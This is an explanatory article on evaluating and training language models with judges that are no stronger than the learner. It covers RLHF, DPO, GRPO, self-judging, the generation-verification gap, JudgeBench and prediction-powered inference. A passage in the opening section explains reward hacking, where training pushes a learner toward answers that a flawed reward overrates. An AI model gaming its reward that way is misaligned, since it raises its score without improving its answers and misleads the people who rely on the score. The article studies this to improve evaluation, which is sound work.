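# Evaluating and training language models with annotators no stronger than they are

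## What changes when the annotator is no stronger than the learner?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text in reply to a prompt. Measuring or improving their answers requires an annotator, which is a person or model that rates an answer or picks the better of two. A language model in this role is called a judge. The model trained on the annotator's verdicts is the learner, which papers often call the policy. The correct verdict, where one exists, is the ground truth, and it comes from an answer key, a program that checks the answer, or experts.

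Annotators used to be people, who are slow and expensive. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that labels from a model cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. The quality of model judgments also looked good enough. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), strong judges agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. But the judges in early work were usually far stronger than the models they graded, and no such judge exists for today's strongest models. That leaves judges of equal or lesser strength, and it is not obvious what they can measure or whether a model can learn anything from them.

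### Measuring a model and training one

An annotator either measures a finished model or supplies the signal from which a model in training learns. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses a prompt that can illustrate both, taken from PRISM, a collection of people's reactions to chatbot answers. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 said it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer.

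A judge model can take the user's place in measuring how good another model's answers are. In the set-up of Lee and colleagues, the judge receives instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the question with two answers numbered 1 and 2, and a last line that asks for the preferred response. The researchers then read off the probabilities the judge assigns to "1" and "2" as the next word, so a verdict is a split such as 0.6 to 0.4. Judges, especially small ones, tend to favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers ask twice, with the answers swapped, and average the results. Repeating this over many prompts, such as the 805 in the test set from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), gives a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the tested model's answer to that of a fixed reference model.

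The judge can be given exactly the same text when its verdict is used for training. Both answers now come from the learner, which has answered the same question twice, once with Zuma and once with Ramaphosa. The verdict labels one answer as better, which makes the two a preference pair. Training on this pair makes the learner more likely to give the preferred answer to similar questions and less likely to give the other.

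Evaluation and training tolerate different mistakes. Suppose an otherwise accurate judge flips a quarter of its verdicts at random. It will then measure a true win rate of $w$ as $0.25 + 0.5w$, so 70% becomes 60% and 60% becomes 55%. The gap between the two models shrinks and takes more prompts to detect, but their order stays the same. Consistent mistakes are worse. Zuma left office as South Africa's president in 2018, so a judge whose training text ends in 2017 will probably mark a correct answer about the current president wrong every time. In a test of 805 prompts, that is one wrong verdict. In training, it teaches the learner something false, and the learner also adapts to whatever the judge rewards. As Liu and colleagues explain, a reward that is accurate on average over the available comparisons can still go badly wrong, because training pushes the learner toward the answers that the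 reward overrates. This is called reward hacking, and it raises the judge's score without improving the answers.

### How a verdict becomes training

Training on answers normally starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model that has only learned to continue text is trained to imitate good answers that people have written. SFT doesn't use comparisons, and it is limited by the supply of good answers. People often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

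That is why the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, has further steps. Annotators compare answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a number $r$, and the probability that answer $w$ beats answer $l$ is usually modeled as $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the learner so that its answers earn more reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model, because the reward model is only reliable for answers like the ones it trained on.

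Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can train the learner on the preference pairs themselves, by making this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\big], \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

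Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer to a prompt and $y_l$ is the other one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the learner gives to an answer after reading the prompt, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to it. $g$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much training has raised an answer's probability, and $\beta$ sets how closely the learner is held to the frozen copy. The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all the pairs. The learner is trained to raise the preferred answer more than the other one, relative to the frozen copy. At the first step the learner and the copy are identical, so every pair gets the same weight in the update. Later, the pairs that the learner still ranks against the label get the most weight.

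The annotator affects this formula only by choosing which answer is $w$ and which is $l$. If a judge labels the South African pair the wrong way round, the same loss trains the learner toward Zuma. The update is larger if the learner had the order right, because the pair then counts as one that the learner ranks wrongly.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human verdicts with those of an AI judge. It goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Anthropic trained a fairly harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. The judge used a short list of written principles instead. Lee and colleagues tried two versions of RLAIF. In one, the judge's labels train a reward model, which they describe as a form of distillation, where one model's knowledge is passed to another. In the other, the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the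 average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one.

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the learner answers one question many times (64 in that paper) and each answer receives a score. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the standard deviation. If a judge accepts one of four answers, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.43, so the accepted answer gets about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. If the judge accepts all four or none, every score equals the mean and the learner has nothing to learn from. The judge therefore needs to tell apart several answers by the same model to the same question, which may be harder than telling a good model from a bad one.

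### The oracle assumption

Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm, a simulator that lets researchers compare training methods cheaply. OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, stood in for human annotators, and the learners were all versions of LLaMA 7B, a model with seven billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts). They listed as a limitation the "assumption of an oracle LLM", a judge much more powerful than the models under study. They granted that the assumption may hold in research but wrote that "this will not be the case when building state-of-the-art models". They considered it promising to use one model as both the simulated annotator and the learner, but left this to future work.

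An oracle annotator often has the right answer where the learner has a wrong one, so its labels correct the learner where correction is most needed. It also makes the learner's improvement easy to explain, because knowledge has passed from a stronger model to a weaker one. Without an oracle, both the corrections and the explanation become doubtful. A model that puts most of its probability on "Zuma" will tend to write that answer and then, as judge, approve it. If such a learner improves anyway, the improvement has to come from something already in it that the comparisons brought out, or from outside help such as an answer key. Evaluation is also harder, because a judge that cannot follow an answer has little basis for saying whether it is brilliant or wrong.

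By late 2026, annotators at the frontier are usually no stronger than the learner, because a developer that has just trained the strongest model has nothing stronger to grade it with. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of what to do when models reach the ceiling of existing tests, typically picks each judge from the three strongest models of the preceding half-year, so older models grade newer ones.

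Training doesn't need a judge where a program can check the result, as with much of mathematics and code. These verifiable rewards have become a standard tool, but they don't cover tasks without checkable answers. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, gives that limit as the reason for training a judge, and adds that nobody had yet validated the judge against the preferences of people who use those languages. Even where answers can be checked, a model may do it better than a rule-based program. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) used rule-based checkers for code and logic, but for science and mathematics a model that checked answers gave results 2.0% better on average than a standard rule-based checker. For tasks with no checkable answer, it relied on a judge that compares each reply with a fixed reference.

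The Chinese company DeepSeek used self-judging, where the learner, or a copy of it, annotates the learner's own answers. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), rules or test cases check the easy-to-verify tasks, and the learner judges its own answers to the rest against a written list of criteria. Reinforcement learning trains it to answer and to judge at the same time. DeepSeek reports "highly robust scoring" from this arrangement. It also used a small, varied set of human annotations, so the model did not improve from its own verdicts alone.

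### What "as strong as" can mean

Papers sometimes mean different things when they describe a judge as no stronger than the learner, and a result under one meaning may not hold under another.

Size is the crudest measure of a model's strength. In one experiment by Lee and colleagues, the judge and learner were the same size and from the same model family, but the judge had been trained to follow instructions in general, while the learner had been trained further on summaries of Reddit posts. They noted that this was not strict self-improvement.

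A stricter condition is that the annotator and learner are the same checkpoint, meaning one saved set of weights fills both roles. Lee and colleagues met this condition in an experiment on helpful dialogue. *AudioRSI* (2026) also meets it. Its model reasons about sound recordings and compares its own lines of reasoning in pairs, and the results add to a separate reward for the final answer. The judge can still either stay fixed or change during training. In the dialogue experiment it stayed frozen while the learner changed, whereas in DeepSeek-V4 it changes whenever the learner does.

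One can also compare the annotator and the learner by their scores on the task, ignoring their weights. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies set-ups in which one model criticises another's answer in front of a judge, and describes every pairing by the share of questions each model solves alone. However, an annotator's skill at judging matters most, and researchers measure it as accuracy on pairs where the ground truth is known.

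These measures can easily disagree, because one model can be a much better annotator than another of the same size that solves just as many problems. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *S2J* that models pick the wrong answer on between 14.9% and 35.2% of the problems they solve correctly themselves. Suppose two models of equal size can each solve 60 of 100 problems, and each model must choose between a right and a wrong answer to every problem. If the models are at opposite ends of that range, and both do no better than a coin flip on the 40 problems they cannot solve, the first judges about 71 pairs correctly and the second about 59.

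Two models with equal scores may also solve different problems. If judge and learner each solve 60 of the 100 problems and fail on the same 40, the judge has little to offer where the learner needs help. But the judge's 60 could also include all 40 that the learner gets wrong, which would make it close to an oracle for this learner. When judge and learner share a checkpoint, that second case is largely ruled out, apart from random variation when a model answers the same question twice. Evidence from two different models with equal scores is therefore weaker support for self-judging than it may look.

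Published results show the same spread. Among the seven-billion-weight models that Sun and colleagues compared, accuracy on RewardBench, a common test of judges, ranged from 75.1% to 88.2%. How well a model judges also depends on the subject. One of these models misjudged 15.3% of the competition mathematics problems it could solve and 47.2% of the graduate-level science questions it could solve. On average, better solvers were better judges. When the researchers put the correct answer into the prompt, all the models reached roughly 95% accuracy, which suggests that a large share of judging errors come from not knowing the answer.

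Models can also be better at judging solutions than at producing them, so that explanation is incomplete. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports an experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Finding such a route can be very hard, but checking a proposed one takes little more than following it. Reward models built on Pythia-1B, a small language model, learned to check these routes without learning to produce them.

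## Can a model recognise a good answer it could not have written?

Hamiltonian cycles are unusually easy to check. Training a model on its own verdicts relies on other tasks being similarly easy to check, so that the model can recognise good answers it only sometimes writes. The possible gain is large. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) pooled the attempts from the whole leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks. A judge that always picked the best attempt would score 98.9%. Some system has therefore already solved almost every task, and the remaining problem is to find the right attempt. Ordinary judges often give competing attempts the same score, which leaves no basis for choosing between them.

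### When checking is easier than producing

Solving a Sudoku puzzle requires search, but checking a filled grid only requires looking for repeated digits. As such puzzles get bigger, the time known methods need to solve them grows exponentially, while the time to check a solution grows far more slowly. The same is true of 3SAT, where the task is to set variables to true or false so that many short conditions all hold.

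In arithmetic this advantage can disappear. The obvious way to check the product of two matrices is to multiply them again, and *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) classes this as a task without a shortcut. Multiplying both sides of the equation by a random column of numbers does catch most wrong products with less computation, but a judge has to know this method and carry it out without mistakes.

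The answer to a factual question has no steps to check, so a model that has never learned who South Africa's president is cannot tell from the answer "Jacob Zuma" whether it is right. Still, people often recognise a name they could not recall, and language models might too.

People can also recognise great prose without being able to write it. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) treats this as a separate, aesthetic kind of gap, and cites earlier work in which models preferred a stronger model's answers to their own but could not match them. Prose has no answer key, so judges are usually tested by whether people agree with them. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used people's preferences as the ground truth for writing tasks. All 11 of its judges accepted too many answers, exceeding the share that deserved acceptance by 23 to 36 percentage points,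 compared with 1 to 7 points on grade-school mathematics.

Lu and colleagues measured how much checking helped on nine benchmarks, using 37 models. It helped more on Sudoku, 3SAT and two sets of mathematics problems than on matrix multiplication or questions about common sense, science or social science.

### What a filter can gain

The simplest way to use a judge is as a filter that keeps the answers it accepts and discards the rest. Suppose that a learner is right with probability $p$, and that the judge accepts a share $t$ of the right answers and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. ($f$ is the false-positive rate.) Right answers that pass the filter then make up a share $pt$ of all answers, and wrong answers that pass make up $(1-p)f$. An accepted answer is therefore right with probability

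$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

If $p = 0.6$, $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0.5$, a judge given 100 answers accepts 48 of the 60 right ones and 20 of the 40 wrong ones, so 48 of the 68 accepted answers are right, or 71%. If $t$ and $f$ are equal, the expression reduces to $p$, so filtering doesn't raise the share of right answers, however many answers the judge rejects.

Equivalently, filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $t/f$, which raises them from 1.5 to 2.4 in the example. A judge can reject many right answers and still be useful, as long as the learner can write more, but it must accept few wrong ones. Its accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it filters. The judge in the example is correct on 68 of the 100 answers. A stricter judge that accepted half of the right answers and only 5% of the wrong ones would also be correct on 68, but 94% of the answers it accepted would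 be right.

Lu and colleagues call the improvement over $p$ the verifier gain. To test whether it predicts real improvements, they used each of 12 models to check answers from each of the 12, making 144 pairings. The answering model kept trying until the checking model accepted an answer, up to ten times. Real improvements followed the predicted ones, more closely with ten attempts than with three.

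The formula assumes that $p$ is the same for every question, which matters a great deal for training. Suppose the learner always gets 60 of 100 questions right and always gets the other 40 wrong. The same judge still leaves a pool of answers that is 71% right, but only because it has dropped a larger share of the hard questions, and no question has a better answer than before. Filtering improves answers only on questions that the learner sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

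### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, built a measure around this idea, the generation-verification gap. They call the model that answers the generator and the judge the verifier. Let $J(G)$ be the average score of generator $G$'s answers, and let $G_V$ be the same generator after judge $V$ has filtered or reweighted those answers. Then

$$\text{gap}(G, V) = J(G_V) - J(G)$$

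The reweighting happens separately for each question, so a question that the generator always gets wrong adds nothing. A relative version divides each question's gain by the room left for improvement, so a rise from 90% to 92% counts as one fifth, or two of the ten missing points.

Their experiments used Qwen, Llama and Yi models with between half a billion and 72 billion weights. The researchers chose base models, which have only learned to continue text, because later training may already include some self-improvement, which could make the results harder to interpret. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and then judged each answer once. The researchers tried several ways of judging. In one, the judge answered only "Correct" or "Incorrect", and its probability for "Correct" was the score. In another, it wrote a short justification before giving a verdict or a mark from 1 to 10.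 They also ran knockout tournaments in which the judge compared answers in pairs.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, most of the larger models gained two to four percentage points when they judged their own answers by writing a justification and a yes-or-no verdict. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, rose from 49.3% to 52.7%. The smallest models gained almost nothing, although they solved some of the problems. One-word verdicts had erratic effects, ranging from a loss of more than five points for one model to a gain of more than seven for another.

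In these experiments the generator and the judge were the same model, so both changed at once. To separate their effects, Song and colleagues held one fixed and varied the other within the Llama 2 and Qwen 2 families. With a fixed generator, the gap grew with the judge's capacity, meaning the amount of computation used in its initial training. The gap shrank when the judge was fixed and the generator's capacity grew, which they attribute to stronger models making mistakes that are harder to detect. When a smaller model checked a larger one, the gap was not reliably positive. *Variation in Verification* (2025), which covered 12 benchmarks and 15 models, also found that weak generators make errors that are easier to detect. It adds that a strong judge sometimes has little advantage over a weak one because neither gives a useful signal.

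### When judge and generator are equal

When the generator and the judge get stronger together, the generator's improvement narrows the gap and the judge's widens it. The cross-checking results therefore don't settle what happens between equals, which has to be measured directly. Among Song and colleagues' base models, the judge's improvement had the larger effect on the relative gap. In the Qwen 1.5 family, with the judge giving marks from 1 to 10, the relative gap on GSM8K rose from about zero for the smallest model to 15% for the largest, with one small dip on the way. The absolute gap showed no such trend, and the relative gap didn't rise steadily in two of the three families of instruction-trained models they tried.

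Newer models look worse on this measure. Lu and colleagues found that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, which had extra training in step-by-step reasoning, gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. They attribute this to the models already checking themselves while answering. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, against 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. Counting phrases is crude, since a model can write "wait" and then find nothing. But if the explanation is right, the gap is small because the first answer already includes what a second check could add, not because the model checks badly.

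Another cause may be that models tend to accept their own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues compared models from the two Qwen families before and after reasoning training. After the training, the models accepted more of their own wrong answers, even though they became more useful for checking models from other families. Having a model check another of equal strength is therefore more promising than having it check itself, at least if the two come from different families.

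Some tasks showed almost no gap. Song and colleagues tested Qwen 2 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion weights on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with short answers. The models answered 14%, 29% and 41% correctly, and having them judge their own answers changed each figure by less than one percentage point. The researchers argue that a model either learned the fact or didn't, so judging its own answer adds little.

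On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen 2 model solved 8.8% and gained another 17 points from filtering, which nearly tripled its score. The smaller Qwen 2 models and the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 gained nothing. Song and colleagues suspect that most models' training text included people checking mathematics but rarely anyone checking a Sudoku grid. A model can fail to judge answers that are easy to check in principle if it hasn't learned how to check them.

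### Recognising facts before recalling them

Davidson and colleagues came to a different conclusion about facts. They invented 150, such as "Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari", and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. During training, they tested whether the models could state each fact, confirm it, and reject a false version. Every model learned to verify the facts before it could state them, and in most cases the gap then closed with more training. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall of the original facts collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and then levelled off.

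In one experiment, researchers asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models about stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They couldn't control what these commercial models had read, so they compared topics that people write about a lot with topics they rarely mention. The models could neither recall nor recognise the most obscure facts, and they could do both for the best-covered ones. In between, they could recognise answers that they could not reliably give. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones.

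Under the filtering formula, those figures would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%. That is too optimistic for a model judging its own answers, because the wrong scores in the test came from the researchers. GPT 5.4 finds its own wrong scores plausible, so as a judge it would probably accept more than 12% of them. Davidson and colleagues draw this distinction themselves. They are mainly concerned with a person asking a model whether a claim is true, and they did not test whether a model can pick the best of several answers of its own.

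This may also explain the conflict with the result from Song and colleagues, whose models judged their own answers. Davidson and colleagues offer another explanation, that the facts in Natural Questions had appeared often enough in training for models to recall them as well as they recognise them. That does not fit well with models that got most of the questions wrong, unless the facts they missed had hardly appeared in training. Song and colleagues' result is the more direct evidence on the narrower question of whether a model can filter its own factual answers. It is not conclusive, because it comes from older models and from one-word verdicts, the less reliable way of judging.

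Facts that change also cause problems for a judge. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one. Such a model could write "Cyril Ramaphosa" and then, as judge, also accept "Jacob Zuma". The commercial models showed some signs of this with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. They were more likely to accept a wrong song for a given rank if it had held that rank a week earlier or later than if it was a random song from the top ten.

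### Judging questions that the judge cannot answer

If judging depends on knowing the answer, a judge should do worst on questions it cannot solve. Early results fit this prediction. *LiveBench* (2024) reported error rates too high for practical use when models judged competition mathematics and logic puzzles. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), no judge scored above 70% on pairs of answers to GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, where guessing gets 50%. But hard questions may be hard to judge for other reasons, so these results don't show that the judges erred because they couldn't solve the questions themselves.

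*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared solving and judging on the same questions. It used questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and paired one right GPT-4o answer with one wrong one to make 350 pairs. Because the same model wrote both answers, a judge can't succeed by choosing the stronger model's style. This matters because *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) found that judges of mathematics were much more accurate when the right answer came from a clearly better model than the wrong one. In JudgeBench, the judge sees each pair in both orders and gets no credit if it contradicts itself.

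| Model | All: solves | All: judges | Coding: solves | Coding: judges | Maths: solves | Maths: judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 73.8% | 59.5% | 58.9% | 75.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 88.1% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 63.3% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 64.3% | 26.2% | 37.5% | 64.3% |

Overall, each model's score as a judge is close to its score as a solver, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are highly correlated. But a judge can be right by luck. Suppose GPT-4o picked the right answer whenever it could solve the question and otherwise guessed separately in each order, which would earn credit one time in four. It would score about 66%, well above its actual 56.6%. The other three models also score below their estimates by this method, so all four must have misjudged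 some questions they could solve, as Sun and colleagues found for smaller models.

A model's own answers can be especially hard for it to judge. When Tan and colleagues rebuilt the test with pairs of answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that model's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. Favouritism cannot explain the drop, since Claude wrote both answers in every pair. Claude's pairs were also harder for other judges, and the test selects questions that the writer answers inconsistently. But those questions matter most when a model trains on its own judgements, because the method needs both right and wrong answers to compare.

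Scores on the original pairs rose quickly once models learned to reason at length. OpenAI's o1-preview reached 75.4%, and by early 2025 o3-mini had reached 80.9% on its highest setting. Such results are less and less informative about judges of equal strength, because GPT-4o, which wrote the pairs, dates from 2024 and any current judge is much stronger. Testing a judge against its equals would require new pairs written by the judge itself or by models at its level.

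The work by Lin and colleagues shows how easy it is to overstate the link between solving and judging. They split questions by whether the judge could answer them, and had it mark answers by three smaller models. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test, Llama 3.1 405B scored 88.8% on questions it could answer and 32.7% on the rest. The scoring method exaggerates this difference, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks that judging requires knowing the answer. The score, called F1, combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and it depends on how many of the answers are right. A judge that accepted everything would score about 95% if nine in ten answers were right, and about 33% if two in ten were. Smaller models usually fail the questions that a large model fails, so a judge that accepted everything would show much the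 same drop.

Lin and colleagues therefore looked at individual questions and controlled for whether the answer being judged was correct. Solving a question and judging it correctly were still correlated, but mostly weakly. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and never above 0.5. The judges' main fault was accepting wrong answers. Even on MMLU-Pro questions that they had answered correctly themselves, strong judges such as Llama 3.1 405B were right only around 60% of the time when the answer they were judging was wrong. A judge that can answer a question doesn't always use that answer when judging, which is one reason to put a reference answer in the prompt.

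### Models that write better than they judge

On some tasks, models may instead be better at producing answers than at telling good ones from bad. According to Davidson and colleagues, "The Generative AI Paradox" (West and colleagues, 2023) described cases where models could match or beat people at producing answers, yet did worse than people at choosing the right answer from a set. These cases don't rule out self-improvement, because a model can be a worse judge than people and still be good enough to improve its own answers.

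In JudgeBench's coding results, which compare each model with itself, all four models also solved more problems than they judged correctly, even though a judge only had to choose between two programs. Tan and colleagues infer that faults in code are harder to spot than logical errors in mathematics. The strongest reasoning models soon overcame this weakness, at least on code written by GPT-4o. On its highest setting, o3-mini judged all 42 coding pairs correctly.

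## How accurately can an equal or weaker judge score a model?

A judge can misjudge many single answers and still give a model roughly the right overall score if it wrongly accepts about as many answers as it wrongly rejects. The two judges in the filtering example, one lenient and one strict, were equally accurate on the same 100 answers, of which 60 were right. But the lenient judge accepted 68 answers and the strict one accepted 32, so they would score the same model at 68% and 32%, when the correct score is 60%.

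Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, studied how wrong such scores can be when the judge is no better than the model, and how much a few expert labels can help. The share of answers that are really right (here 60%) is the true score, and the share that the judge accepts is the proxy score. Judge bias is the proxy score minus the true score. The agreement rate is the share of answers on which the judge's verdict matches the ground truth. In the symbols of the filtering formula, where $p$ is the true score and $t$ and $f$ are the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts,

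$$\text{judge bias} = (1-p)f - p(1-t), \qquad \text{agreement} = pt + (1-p)(1-f)$$

The lenient and strict judges both have an agreement rate of 68%, but the lenient judge has a bias of +8 points and the strict one −28 points. If a judge's bias were the same for every model, it would distort the scores but not change the ranking. However, the bias can differ a great deal between models.

### How a better model can get a lower score

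Suppose a judge grades models on 100 yes/no questions using its own answers as the key, and 80 of those answers are right. Models A and B both get those 80 questions right. On the other 20, A gets 5 right and B gets 15 right. Because the judge is wrong on these 20, a model matches the key only when it is wrong too, which happens 15 times for A and 5 times for B. The judge therefore gives A a score of 95 and B a score of 85, although A's true score is 85 and B's is 95.

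Dorner and colleagues proved that the ranking always reverses completely when questions have two possible answers and every model is right wherever the judge is right. Real models don't fit that description exactly, but the paper cites earlier work which found that a better classifier is mostly right wherever a weaker one is. Adding more answer options weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. If two models that miss the same question choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, A would get 89 and B 83, which is still the wrong order.

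For a realistic test, the researchers used Llama 3 70B's answers as the key for MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam on many subjects. Llama answered 79% of the questions correctly. Ranking the ten best models on a public leaderboard by these scores gave a badly scrambled order, though not a fully reversed one. The researchers also showed a reversal with GPT-4 as judge, but they had to make up models for it by correcting some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers.

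### Why high agreement is not enough

In the yes/no example, the judge agrees with the true key on 80% of each model's answers but still ranks the models wrongly. A judge with an agreement rate of $r$ can misstate a model's score by up to $1-r$ in either direction, because all its mistakes may go the same way. Without further assumptions, it can therefore rank two models safely only if their true scores differ by more than $2(1-r)$. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, GPT-4 agreed with experts about 85% of the time, so the true scores would have to differ by more than about 30 points. Leading models often differ by one or two points, and to rank those safely a judge would need an agreement rate above 99% on each model.

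This is a worst case, and real judges may do much better. Dorner and colleagues also simulated a judge that answered only 60% of MMLU questions correctly and chose a random wrong answer on the rest. It ranked the models almost perfectly. The accuracy of a ranking depends on whether the judge's mistakes favour some models over others, while the agreement rate only measures how often the judge is wrong.

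Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found both patterns among current judges. They had five models rejudge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. All five agreed poorly with the individual votes, scoring between 0.05 and 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But two of them ranked the nine systems almost as the users did.

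| Judge | Pairs of systems ranked differently from users (of 36) | Statistically clear results that matched users' | Pairs where up to 100 verdicts did not reliably give users' result (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2 | 22 of 23 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 22 of 23 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | 17 of 19 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 15 of 17 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15 | 7 of 14 | 16 |

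The last column covers pairs in which users clearly favoured one system. For most of these, Gemini and Haiku needed only 25 verdicts, sometimes fewer than the human votes required. Where the other judges failed, their win rates were usually either on the wrong side of 50%, where more verdicts would not help, or too close to it, where more would help only slowly. The larger Claude models did worse than Haiku, but this doesn't show that their verdicts were worse, because users vote for what they like and one user's vote is a noisy measure of quality.

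### Correcting a judge with a few expert labels

An evaluator can measure a judge's bias and subtract it. This is the idea of prediction-powered inference (PPI), a statistical method from 2023. The judge marks a large number of answers, $N$, and experts and the judge both mark a small number of others, $n$. If $s$ is the expert's verdict (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and $\tilde{s}$ is the judge's, the estimate of the true score is

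$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde{s}_j)$$

Suppose the judge accepts 70% of 10,000 answers. On another 100 answers, it accepts 72 and experts accept 61. The judge's rate there is 11 points too high, so we subtract 11 from 70 and estimate the true score at 59%. This estimate is right on average even if the judge is flawed, as long as the experts label a random sample. A refined version weights the judge's verdicts by how well they track the experts'. If the judge is useless, the weight falls to zero and the estimate is the experts' average.

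The correction is itself uncertain, because it comes from only 100 answers. Dorner and colleagues measure what the judge adds by asking how many expert labels would give the same precision without it. That number is at most the number of labels actually used, multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the expert's verdict and the judge's, and $\rho^2$ is the share of the variation in the expert's verdicts that the judge's verdicts account for. Extra judge labels can remove the uncertainty due to that share, but only expert labels can reduce the rest. If $\rho^2$ is 0.5, then 100 expert labels and a million judge labels give an estimate no more precise than 200 expert labels alone would. For the same 100 expert labels to match the precision of 1,000, $\rho^2$ would have to be at least 0.9.

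Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method (one that is correct on average) is more precise than the refined version of PPI for right-or-wrong verdicts on randomly chosen answers.

$\rho$ can't be inferred from the agreement rate either. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of its answers at random without reading them. The judge agrees with the experts on 82% of the answers, and its average score equals the model's accuracy. But its verdicts are unrelated to which answers are right, so $\rho$ is zero and using the judge saves no expert labels. The evaluator can confirm that the average is right only by collecting enough expert labels to measure the model's accuracy directly.

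### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues' main theorem shows that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 for any judge whose agreement rate is at least 0.5 and no higher than the model's own true score. Such a judge can therefore at most halve the number of expert labels an evaluator needs, for example from 1,000 to 500.

Most cases fall well short of that. Let model and judge each answer 80% of a set of yes/no questions correctly, with independent errors. The judge accepts an answer when it matches its own, which happens when both are right (64%) or both are wrong (4%), so the proxy score is 68%. The covariance between the two verdicts is $0.64 - 0.8 \times 0.68 = 0.096$, and

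$$\rho^2 = \frac{0.096^2}{(0.8 \times 0.2)(0.68 \times 0.32)} \approx 0.26$$

This makes 100 expert labels worth about 136. A judge with the same 80% agreement rate could raise that to at most 160 on this model, if it caught every wrong answer and its only mistakes were marking correct answers wrong.

The gain approaches the limit of two when model and judge are both nearly perfect. Suppose each is 99% accurate, again with independent errors. Of 10,000 answers, 100 are wrong, and the judge rejects 99 of them. It also rejects 99 of the 9,900 right answers, so half of its rejections are false alarms. Then $\rho^2$ is about 0.49, and 100 labels used with the judge are worth about 196 without it. To do much better, the judge would have to make fewer mistakes than the model.

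A judge is less useful when it shares the model's mistakes than when its mistakes are independent. In the example with models A and B, where each model is right wherever the judge is, $\rho^2$ is below 0.01, so adding the judge makes 100 expert labels about as informative as 101. Dorner and colleagues proved that this gain cannot exceed 12.5% for yes/no questions with errors nested in this way.

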